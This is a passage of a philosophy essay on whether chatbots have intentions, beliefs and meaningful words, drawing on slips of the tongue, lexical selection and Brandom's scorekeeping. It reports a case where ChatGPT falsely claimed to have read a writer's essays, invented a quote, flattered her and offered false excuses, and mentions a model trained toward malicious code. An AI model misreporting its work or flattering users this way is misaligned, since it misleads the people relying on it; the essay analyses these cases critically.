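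Kwon's results are evidence of a state that carries information about the user's intention. But representing someone's intention is different from having one. A shop assistant may see that a customer wants to hear that a coat suits him, without intending to tell him so. Qwen-3B's replies often ignored a wish that the probe could detect perfectly, so a chatbot may represent what a user wants without aiming to provide it. The chatbot in the experiment is also in the position of Grice's listener, who has to work out what someone else is trying to do. A Gricean speaker needs that ability too, so Kwon's results remove one objection to the idea that a model could have a communicative intention.

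Models also have trouble with what people imply. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition*, tested whether models notice when a speaker suggests something and then takes it back. For example, if Bo offers to help and Aya says that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, she suggests that Bo could buy them. If she adds that Cai must have done it by now, she withdraws the suggestion.

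The strongest models tested, such as GPT-5.4 Thinking, matched people at recognising simpler suggestions, for instance that "some" suggests "not all". On suggestions from natural conversations, models struggled to do better than chance. In many cases they also gave the right answer without seeing the context or what the speaker had said, so some of their successes may come from guessing what is usually true.

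The closest thing to an aim directed at a person appears in a model whose training had disposed it to write malicious code. When Gurnee and colleagues studied this model, their lens picked out "secretly" and "trick". They describe such words as internal signatures of the model's intentions. Tricking does involve someone to be tricked, but the word alone doesn't show that the model is trying to trick anyone, since someone reading the code might also think of "trick". And even a real aim to trick the user, like that of Grice's man who plants a handkerchief, would succeed only if the audience failed to recognise it, whereas a communicative intention works by being recognised.

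Asking a chatbot what it meant is an unreliable way to find out. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and then explain how it had done so. It printed that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Inside the model, one set of features had estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. The example shows that a chatbot can print a plausible description of a process that didn't take place, though people also give mistaken accounts of how they do things.

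### From behaviour to beliefs and desires

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever defend the "Whole Hog Thesis", that systems like ChatGPT have understanding, knowledge, beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from what chatbots plainly seem to do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, and think philosophers are wrong to start from how the systems work internally. They argue that something that answers a question normally knows the answer, something that knows it also believes it, and something that acts has intentions.

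Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept these connections and reason in the opposite direction. They can say that chatbots have no intentions, and therefore don't answer questions but only print strings that people treat as answers. The connections are also less strict than the argument needs. A station sign answers the question of when the next train leaves, but nobody thinks it has beliefs. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a chatbot, unlike a sign, can answer follow-up questions on almost anything. This makes the comparison with people more plausible, but the case then rests on the whole range of what chatbots do, and it is then reasonable to ask what produces that range.

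Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look at both the machinery and the behaviour. They consider five conditions that internal states might have to meet to represent the world:

- they carry information about it;
- they help to cause what the system does;
- they combine in the ways that ordinary reasoning does;
- their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent;
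- they came about through some kind of selection.

The later experiments provide the most evidence for the conditions about causes and reasoning, since changing "Texas" to "California" changed the answer as someone reasoning about states and capitals would expect.

Goldstein and Levinstein say that a system must also have dispositions to act if it is to have beliefs and desires. They found the way language models play games "suggestive" of the necessary plans. Gurnee and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They told a model that its last choice, A, had made it either happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. The lens picked out words like "repeat" in one case and "switch" in the other, and swapping these states reversed the model's choice. So the model had a state that functioned like a decision. It is much less clear that it had a desire, because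 the researchers supplied the happiness or sadness in the prompt and told the model to take it into account.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes the stronger claim that "language agents" can have beliefs and desires according to a wide range of theories. These agents are programs that combine a language model with stored text about their goals, plans and past observations. On some theories, to believe something is just to be disposed to behave in certain ways, and the agents have such dispositions. On Jerry Fodor's theory, beliefs and desires are sentences in an inner language, which in these agents is English. *AI Wellbeing* accepts that philosophers who tie belief more closely to the inner workings of human minds may disagree.

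Language agents could also come closer to Bratman's kind of commitment. If an agent stores the sentence "Book the 9.15 to Leeds", the plan can last through many later steps, rule out other trains, and lead the agent to look for a seat. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that there is still little evidence about how memory, tools and the ability to act affect what such systems understand.

However, an intentionalist can't easily use the stored plan to explain why the agent's words have meaning. The plan is about a train to Leeds only if the sentence "Book the 9.15 to Leeds" already means something, and the language model may have written that sentence too. If the model's words need an intention to give them meaning, that intention has to come from somewhere other than the plan they express.

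## Words explained by mechanism and social convention

If words don't depend on intentions, we don't need to look for an intention behind a chatbot's words. Slips of the tongue are good evidence that words don't depend on intentions, because people who make them say words they didn't intend to say. In *Just Words* (2021), Stojnić used research on such slips to argue against Kaplan, and Stone and Stojnić later extended the argument to chatbots.

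### How someone can intend "cat" and say "rat"

Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae. The leading psychological models, as Stojnić summarises them, divide the production of her sentence into stages:

1. She forms the thought she wants to express, without yet choosing any words.
2. Her concept of cats activates the entry for "cat" in her mental lexicon, the part of her long-term memory that stores words. The entry contains the word's meaning and grammar, for example that it is a noun with a plural. Activation also spreads to related concepts and their entries, such as "dog" and "rat". The most active entry wins. This step is lexical selection.
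3. Further steps work out the winning word's form, put its sounds in order and plan the movements that produce them.

The models disagree about whether a later stage can begin before an earlier one has finished, but Stojnić's argument doesn't depend on this.

Different stages produce different errors. If "rat" happens to be more active than "cat", the contestant will say "Rats belong to the family Felidae." Someone may ask for a "tennis bat" for the same reason. Other slips happen when a speaker selects the right words but puts their sounds in the wrong places, as in "fig beet" for "big feet".

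The contestant intended to say "cats" but accidentally said "rats", so intending to use a word is neither sufficient nor necessary for using it. Stojnić compares such speakers to someone who tries to pick up a racket and accidentally picks up a bat. He is holding a bat regardless of what he meant to grab.

On Stojnić's account, the word someone utters is the one whose entry in their mental lexicon was chosen at lexical selection. Two people utter the same word if causal chains lead from both their entries back to the same coining. In Mbabaram, an Australian language, the word for a dog sounds like "dog". No causal chain connects it with the English word, so they are different words despite having the same sound and meaning.

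People can also coin a word without noticing. English "parent" and Italian "parente", which means "relative", both come from one Latin word. If nobody had coined anything since, Stojnić would have to count them as the same word. She argues that when a community settles on a new meaning, it creates a new word that reuses the old one's sound or spelling.

### What an intentionalist can say about slips

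An intentionalist could insist that the contestant intended to say "rats" at some level she wasn't aware of. Stojnić finds this implausible, since she said "rats" because it was more active than the word she was aiming for, whatever she intended. It would also be odd for a follower of Kaplan to defend such an intention, because Kaplan gave speakers authority over which words they use, and the contestant would say she intended "cats".

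A more promising view requires a less specific intention. The contestant didn't intend to say "rats", but she did intend to answer the question in English. On this view, a chatbot without intentions can't produce a word even by accident, because it isn't trying to say anything. Verbal tics and sleep-talking are better counterexamples than ordinary slips, which can't refute the view because people who make them are trying to say something. The sleeping woman who mutters "Feynman" isn't trying to tell anyone anything, but she does seem to utter the name. The intentionalist would have to answer that she only makes a noise that resembles it, or that the intentions she had when she learned the name are enough to make the noise count as the name.

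Even if something else determines the word, the speaker's intentions might help determine whom it refers to. Radulescu finds it reasonable that a name can't refer to someone who doesn't bear it, so a speaker who says "Sue" when she means Ann hasn't referred to Ann. But many people are called Ann, and he suggests that we may need the speaker's intentions to explain which one she refers to. Stojnić is inclined to agree with Kaplan that each Ann has her own name. If so, a speaker who knows several Anns has an entry for each, and lexical selection determines which one she uses.

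Miller considers Stojnić's objection to intentionalism a good one, but his example of the thief in the dark is as much a problem for her account as for Kaplan's. The thief's entries for both words are presumably active, and it isn't clear that his utterance comes from only one of them. Stojnić limits her account to utterances that come from a single entry, so it doesn't yet determine which word he uttered.

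### Two ways to say "rat"

"Cat" and "rat" differ by one sound, so the contestant's slip could have happened at either of two stages. Stojnić discusses a similar case, in which someone who wants to say that her grandmother died says "My grandmother lied." If lexical selection yielded "lied", she uttered the word "lied". If it yielded "died" and the sounds went wrong afterwards, she uttered "died" but mispronounced it. Her listeners may not be able to tell which happened.

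Stojnić accepts this consequence. She warns against confusing the word someone utters with what we would report that person as saying, because such reports vary with our purposes. Reverend Spooner supposedly told a student, "You have tasted the whole worm." We can report him as saying that the student had wasted the whole term if we want to explain why he was angry, or that the student had tasted a worm if we want to tell a funny story.

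This makes the quiz a weaker example than it looks. Stone and Stojnić note that the contestant would lose the point even if everyone could see she had made a slip, and they take this as support for the view that her sentence was false. But she would also lose the point if she had selected "cats" and mispronounced it, and on Stojnić's account she would then have said something true about cats. The quizmaster's ruling depends on what he hears, so it fits Hawthorne and Lepore's appeal to local standards at least as well. "Tennis bat" is a better example for Stojnić, because nobody mispronounces "racket" as "bat".

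### From a speaker's memory to a model's parameters

Stone and Stojnić argue that training gives a language model something comparable to a mental lexicon. Early in training, the contextual embeddings for different occurrences of "racket" vary more or less at random. Some occur near words such as "tennis", "fault" and "love", and others near "hear", "awful" and "din". As the model learns to predict these nearby words, the embeddings for the two groups move apart, although nobody has labeled them as two words.

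Human learners also have to work out which words they are hearing. A child who knows "racket" only as the thing used in tennis could hear "Cut the racket!" and conclude that someone wants a tennis racket cut in half, or that another word sounds the same. She must also work out where words begin and end, since "I want a racket" can sound just like "I want to rack it". Stone and Stojnić cite experiments suggesting that people and computer models use similar statistical evidence to find these boundaries.

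The items a model learns in this way have a history, because people wrote the training text using words they had learned from other people. One such chain of uses traces the word "racket", as in tennis, back to Arabic. Stone and Stojnić hold that when a chatbot prints "racket", it selects an item connected with one of these chains. A wave that leaves the letters of "Spain" in the sand doesn't select anything, and the shape it leaves has no connection with anyone's use of the word.

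This account could also explain the two slips of paper from the Chinese Room. The rules led the man to write the earlier slip because of how Chinese speakers use the characters, but his doodle resembled a Chinese sentence by chance. Whether the earlier slip carries Chinese words then depends on whether the rulebook, or the man and the rulebook together, selects words in the relevant sense.

Some chatbot output may still fail the test. A model's vocabulary can include "glitch tokens", units of text that hardly ever occurred in its training text, and a prompt containing one can make the output erratic. Stone and Stojnić allow that such output might contain a different word from the one it appears to contain, or no word at all. They don't think these rare failures cast doubt on normal output, just as a garbled sentence doesn't show that its speaker never uses words.

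### Does a model select words at all?

A language model doesn't store an entry for "metaphysics" with a meaning and a part of speech, and it may receive the word in three pieces, so a sceptic may object that it has no lexicon. But on most of the psychological models that Stojnić relies on, a person's memory doesn't hold all the information about a word in one place either. An entry is the one for "dog" because of its connections with concepts, grammar and sounds. A pattern spread over many of a language model's parameters could have connections of this kind.

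A more serious difficulty is that a chatbot computes a contextual embedding for a text unit only after drawing that unit at random from its list of probabilities. The embedding for "racket" therefore comes too late to explain why the model printed "racket". It is better evidence of how a model reads a word than of how it chooses one. The studies that Stone and Stojnić cite are mainly about BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap, rather than writing replies from left to right as a chatbot does.

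To find something like lexical selection in a chatbot, we would have to look at its states before it draws a word. The experiments on rhyming poems found such states for "rabbit" and "habit", but didn't test homonyms such as "bat".

The random draw also has no obvious counterpart in Stojnić's account. Suppose a model's internal state strongly favours "cat", but the draw produces "rat". If the draw is the selection, it selects only a spelling, which different words could share. If the earlier state is the selection, the "rat" on the screen might be a misprinted "cat". Stone and Stojnić say that identifying the selected item requires examining patterns of activation and how they lead to the output, which they admit isn't straightforward.

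### Parrots, tape recorders and chatbots

In *Just Words*, Stojnić denied that parrots and recording devices utter words. She wrote that parrots only mimic sounds and lack the human mental lexicon and language faculty. Chatbots lack these too, and they learn differently. A child can pick up a word after hearing it very few times, whereas training adjusts a model gradually over an enormous amount of text. Stone and Stojnić acknowledge such differences but think that models have still acquired language, "just not in a way that is human-like".

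The argument from slips shows that selection can settle which word a person utters even when her intention doesn't match. But in every slip a human mind does the selecting, so someone could accept everything Stojnić says about "tennis bat" and still hold that only a human language faculty can select words.

Phone autocorrect is a case between people and chatbots. Suppose a woman types "The docks are closed on Sunday", her phone changes "docks" to "ducks", and she sends the message without looking. The software selected "ducks" from its own list and the woman never had the word in mind, but most people would still say that the message contains the word "ducks". An intentionalist can reply that she was at least trying to send a message in English, so the case doesn't show that a chatbot can produce words when nobody is trying to say anything. But it does suggest that a word need not be selected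 in a human brain.

Stone and Stojnić go further with an imaginary program that finds relevant passages in a store of text and joins them with simple paraphrases. They stipulate that the program is mindless but hold that its output is in English, because the passages and the substituted words have the right histories. This program is much more like a tape recorder than a person. If it produces words, it is hard to see why a recording of someone saying "racket" doesn't contain one. Stojnić could answer that a recorder only replays a word that someone else uttered, while the program makes new choices. That distinction is reasonable, but it depends on whether something makes a choice, not on whether it has a human mental lexicon. The later account therefore requires less than the one in *Just Words*.

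### Why the words keep their meaning

Stone and Stojnić think an English word produced by a chatbot automatically has its standing meaning. The contestant who said "rats" instead of "cats" didn't intend the word to mean rats, since she didn't intend to say it, but it still meant rats and not cats.

Kripke's case of a pet aardvark named Napoleon seems to be a counterexample. If the owner can take the emperor's name and use it for her pet, a word apparently keeps its old reference only if the speaker intends it to. Stone and Stojnić answer that the owner has created a second name with the same spelling. This explains why "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" can't be about the emperor in its first half and the aardvark in its second.

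They protect the principle partly by how they count words. If a new meaning always makes a new word, no word can lose its meaning. The difficult question is then which word someone has produced. When a chatbot prints "Napoleon will need ants and termites", we have to know which "Napoleon" it is before we can say that the name has its standing meaning. So a word's meaning "comes for free", as Stone and Stojnić put it, only if the process that produced the word settles which word it is.

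### Moves in chess and moves in conversation

Standing meanings depend on conventions. On Lewis's account, people take part in a convention by doing what they expect others to do, and Stone and Stojnić accept that chatbots don't do this. They think it is enough that developers have designed chatbots to act in accord with conventions. A chess program doesn't intentionally follow the rules of chess, but when it prints "Nf3", chess notation for moving a knight to the square f3, we are entitled to treat this as a move.

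If the wind blows a pawn forward one square, the new position may fit the rules of chess, but nobody has made a move. A chess program is different because its calculations depend on those rules. A language model's calculations similarly depend on how people use English.

The programmers of an ordinary chess program write the rules into it and decide what its symbols stand for. Its moves could therefore get their meaning from the programmers, as the words on a railway sign get theirs from the people who wrote it. But nobody wrote the rules of English into a chatbot, so a chatbot is more like a chess network trained only on records of games. If such a network prints "Nf3" during a game, its opponent will move the knight for it and reply, although no programmer told the network how knights move. This analogy supports Stone and Stojnić's view better than their own does.

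But if the network prints "Nf3" in an empty office, the string still describes a knight move, although no player has made one. The output becomes a move only when people have set up a game and agreed to treat it that way. The analogy therefore gives more support to the claim that a chatbot's sentence has its standing meaning than to the claim that the chatbot has told anyone anything. Stone and Stojnić make only the first claim.

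### Commitments and who answers for them

The philosopher Robert Brandom explains meaning by a practice of giving and asking for reasons. If a woman tells her friend that the train leaves at three, she commits herself to that claim and should accept what follows from it, for example that someone who arrives at half past three will miss the train. Her friend can ask how she knows. If the timetable lists the departure at two, she is no longer entitled to the claim and should withdraw it. Brandom calls keeping track of one another's commitments and entitlements "scorekeeping".

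*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) applies this account to language models and concludes that people do all the scorekeeping. They assess a model's output, but the model undertakes no commitments. Fenoglio thinks more capable models wouldn't change this, because being committed is a position in a practice, not an ability. A spectator at a trial may know more law than the judge but still can't convict anyone. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine that position.

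The spectator can't convict anyone, but her word "guilty" means the same as the judge's. So a chatbot's lack of standing doesn't by itself make its words meaningless. Fenoglio also holds that text has no meaning on its own, and that meaning arises when people take the text up and assess it. But suppose a chatbot prints "Sydney is the capital of Australia" in a file that nobody opens for a year. The person who finally opens it discovers that the sentence was already false. Fenoglio could reply that the sentence was open to assessment all along, because English speakers have a practice of assessing such sentences. This is plausible, but the sentence's meaning would then depend on a community's practice instead of on its reader, which is close to Stone and Stojnić's view.

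Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, distinguishes being sensitive to norms from being responsible for meeting them. If a chatbot prints that Sydney is the capital of Australia and a user corrects it, it will typically print an apology and use "Canberra" for the rest of the conversation. Its output adjusts to the norm that one should correct mistakes. Leighton denies that the chatbot takes responsibility for its mistake, partly because it may print "Sydney" again in a new conversation. Some chatbots can save notes between conversations, but Leighton replies that retrieving an earlier claim isn't the same as taking responsibility for it.

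Repeating the error isn't strong evidence on this point, because a man with severe memory loss might withdraw a claim today and make it again tomorrow, and we would still say he had asserted it both times. Leighton's point about accountability is more persuasive. If a traveler misses a flight because of a chatbot's false answer, she can blame the developers, the company that offered the service, or herself for not checking. It is much less clear what it would mean to blame the model. She can stop trusting it, but people also stop trusting a broken thermometer without blaming it.

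Leighton thinks a sentence must be answerable to the facts to be about the world, but that this answerability can come from the people who use it. A map of Pittsburgh doesn't update itself when a new street opens, but it represents the city because its users treat a missing street as an error and correct it. Likewise, a chatbot's sentence about Canberra can be right or wrong because English speakers hold such sentences to the facts, even if the chatbot does not. Leighton notes that this would not be enough on theories that require intentions or causal links. The explanation must also be supplemented with Stone and Stojnić's causal histories, because people could check a sentence left by the waves against the facts too.

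### The essays that ChatGPT hadn't read

Stone and Stojnić's main example is a conversation with ChatGPT that Amanda Guinzburg published as screenshots in June 2025. She wanted help choosing essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked how ChatGPT would know which were strongest, it printed, "I'll know by reading them, the same way an editor or agent would". She sent a link to an essay, and ChatGPT called it "a stunning piece" without having retrieved the text.

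Later, Guinzburg asked why a reply hadn't mentioned Madonna or Instagram. ChatGPT claimed to be reading every word, and praised her description of Instagram as "a collective adolescent breakdown", which she hadn't written. After she pointed this out, it printed an apology with the excuse that the website Substack restricts access. It added that it could usually read posts on Medium, but it hadn't read her articles there either.

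Stone and Stojnić argue that we can call these statements false only if they mean something. Someone who thinks they are meaningless could say instead that ChatGPT printed strings that led Guinzburg to false beliefs. That is true of some of them, but being misleading is different from being false, since a true sentence can also mislead. By the time she got the excuse about Substack, Guinzburg had good reason not to believe anything ChatGPT printed, but its suggestion that it had read the Medium articles was false whether or not she believed it.

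This is good reason to think that critics of chatbots normally assume the output has meaning, but it doesn't show that they are right to assume it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that the statements are false only if we interpret them as Guinzburg did, as though a competent English speaker had written them. To answer this, Stone and Stojnić need their account of what makes the output English, because the exchange alone isn't enough.

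The word "I" creates a further problem, because by convention it stands for the speaker, and Stone and Stojnić don't want to assume that ChatGPT is a speaker who performs speech acts. If nobody is speaking, perhaps "I am actually reading them" isn't about anyone, and so isn't false. They could say that "I" stands for whatever produced the sentence, as it does when a vending machine displays "I am out of order". That rule would need restricting, since the "I" in a photocopied love letter doesn't stand for the photocopier. But we may not need an exact rule to assess the sentence, because nothing "I" could stand for, whether the model, the whole ChatGPT service or the company behind it, was reading Guinzburg's essays.

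Stone and Stojnić won't endorse ChatGPT's compliment, "your piece is stunning", as true, because they think "stunning" requires an aesthetic judgement that ChatGPT can't make. But suppose the essay is stunning. A student who says so without having read it has arguably said something true, while misleading his teacher into thinking he has read it. If this is right, ChatGPT's compliment was faulty because ChatGPT had made no judgement, not because the sentence was false.

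### False sentences and lies

Whether a false sentence is a lie can depend on who or what produced it. In one of Stone and Stojnić's thought experiments, hidden human workers type all the replies. If one of them typed "I am actually reading them" without having opened the essays, she would be lying to Guinzburg. If the program that joins stored passages produced the same words, nobody would call the program a liar. Stone and Stojnić hold that the sentence has the same meaning in both cases, and it would be equally false.

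A liar says something she believes to be false, usually to deceive someone. Whether ChatGPT lied therefore depends on whether it had such beliefs and aims, which can't be determined from the transcript. People who lie often add details and change their story when caught, and ChatGPT's replies followed the same pattern. But raters often prefer agreement and praise to disappointment, so training on their preferences could produce confident excuses even if nothing in the model aims to deceive.

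A machine might also make an assertion without lying, as an honest person does when she is mistaken. On Brandom's account, it would have to undertake a commitment, and Fenoglio and Leighton both deny that current models do this. If they are right, someone else might have made the assertion. If a bank's computer sends a customer the wrong balance, the bank has told her something false, because it set up the system to report balances on its behalf. It is harder to believe that OpenAI told Guinzburg it was reading her essays, since nobody there chose the sentence or knew about it. But OpenAI can be responsible for the sentence without having asserted it, as a manufacturer can be for a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature.
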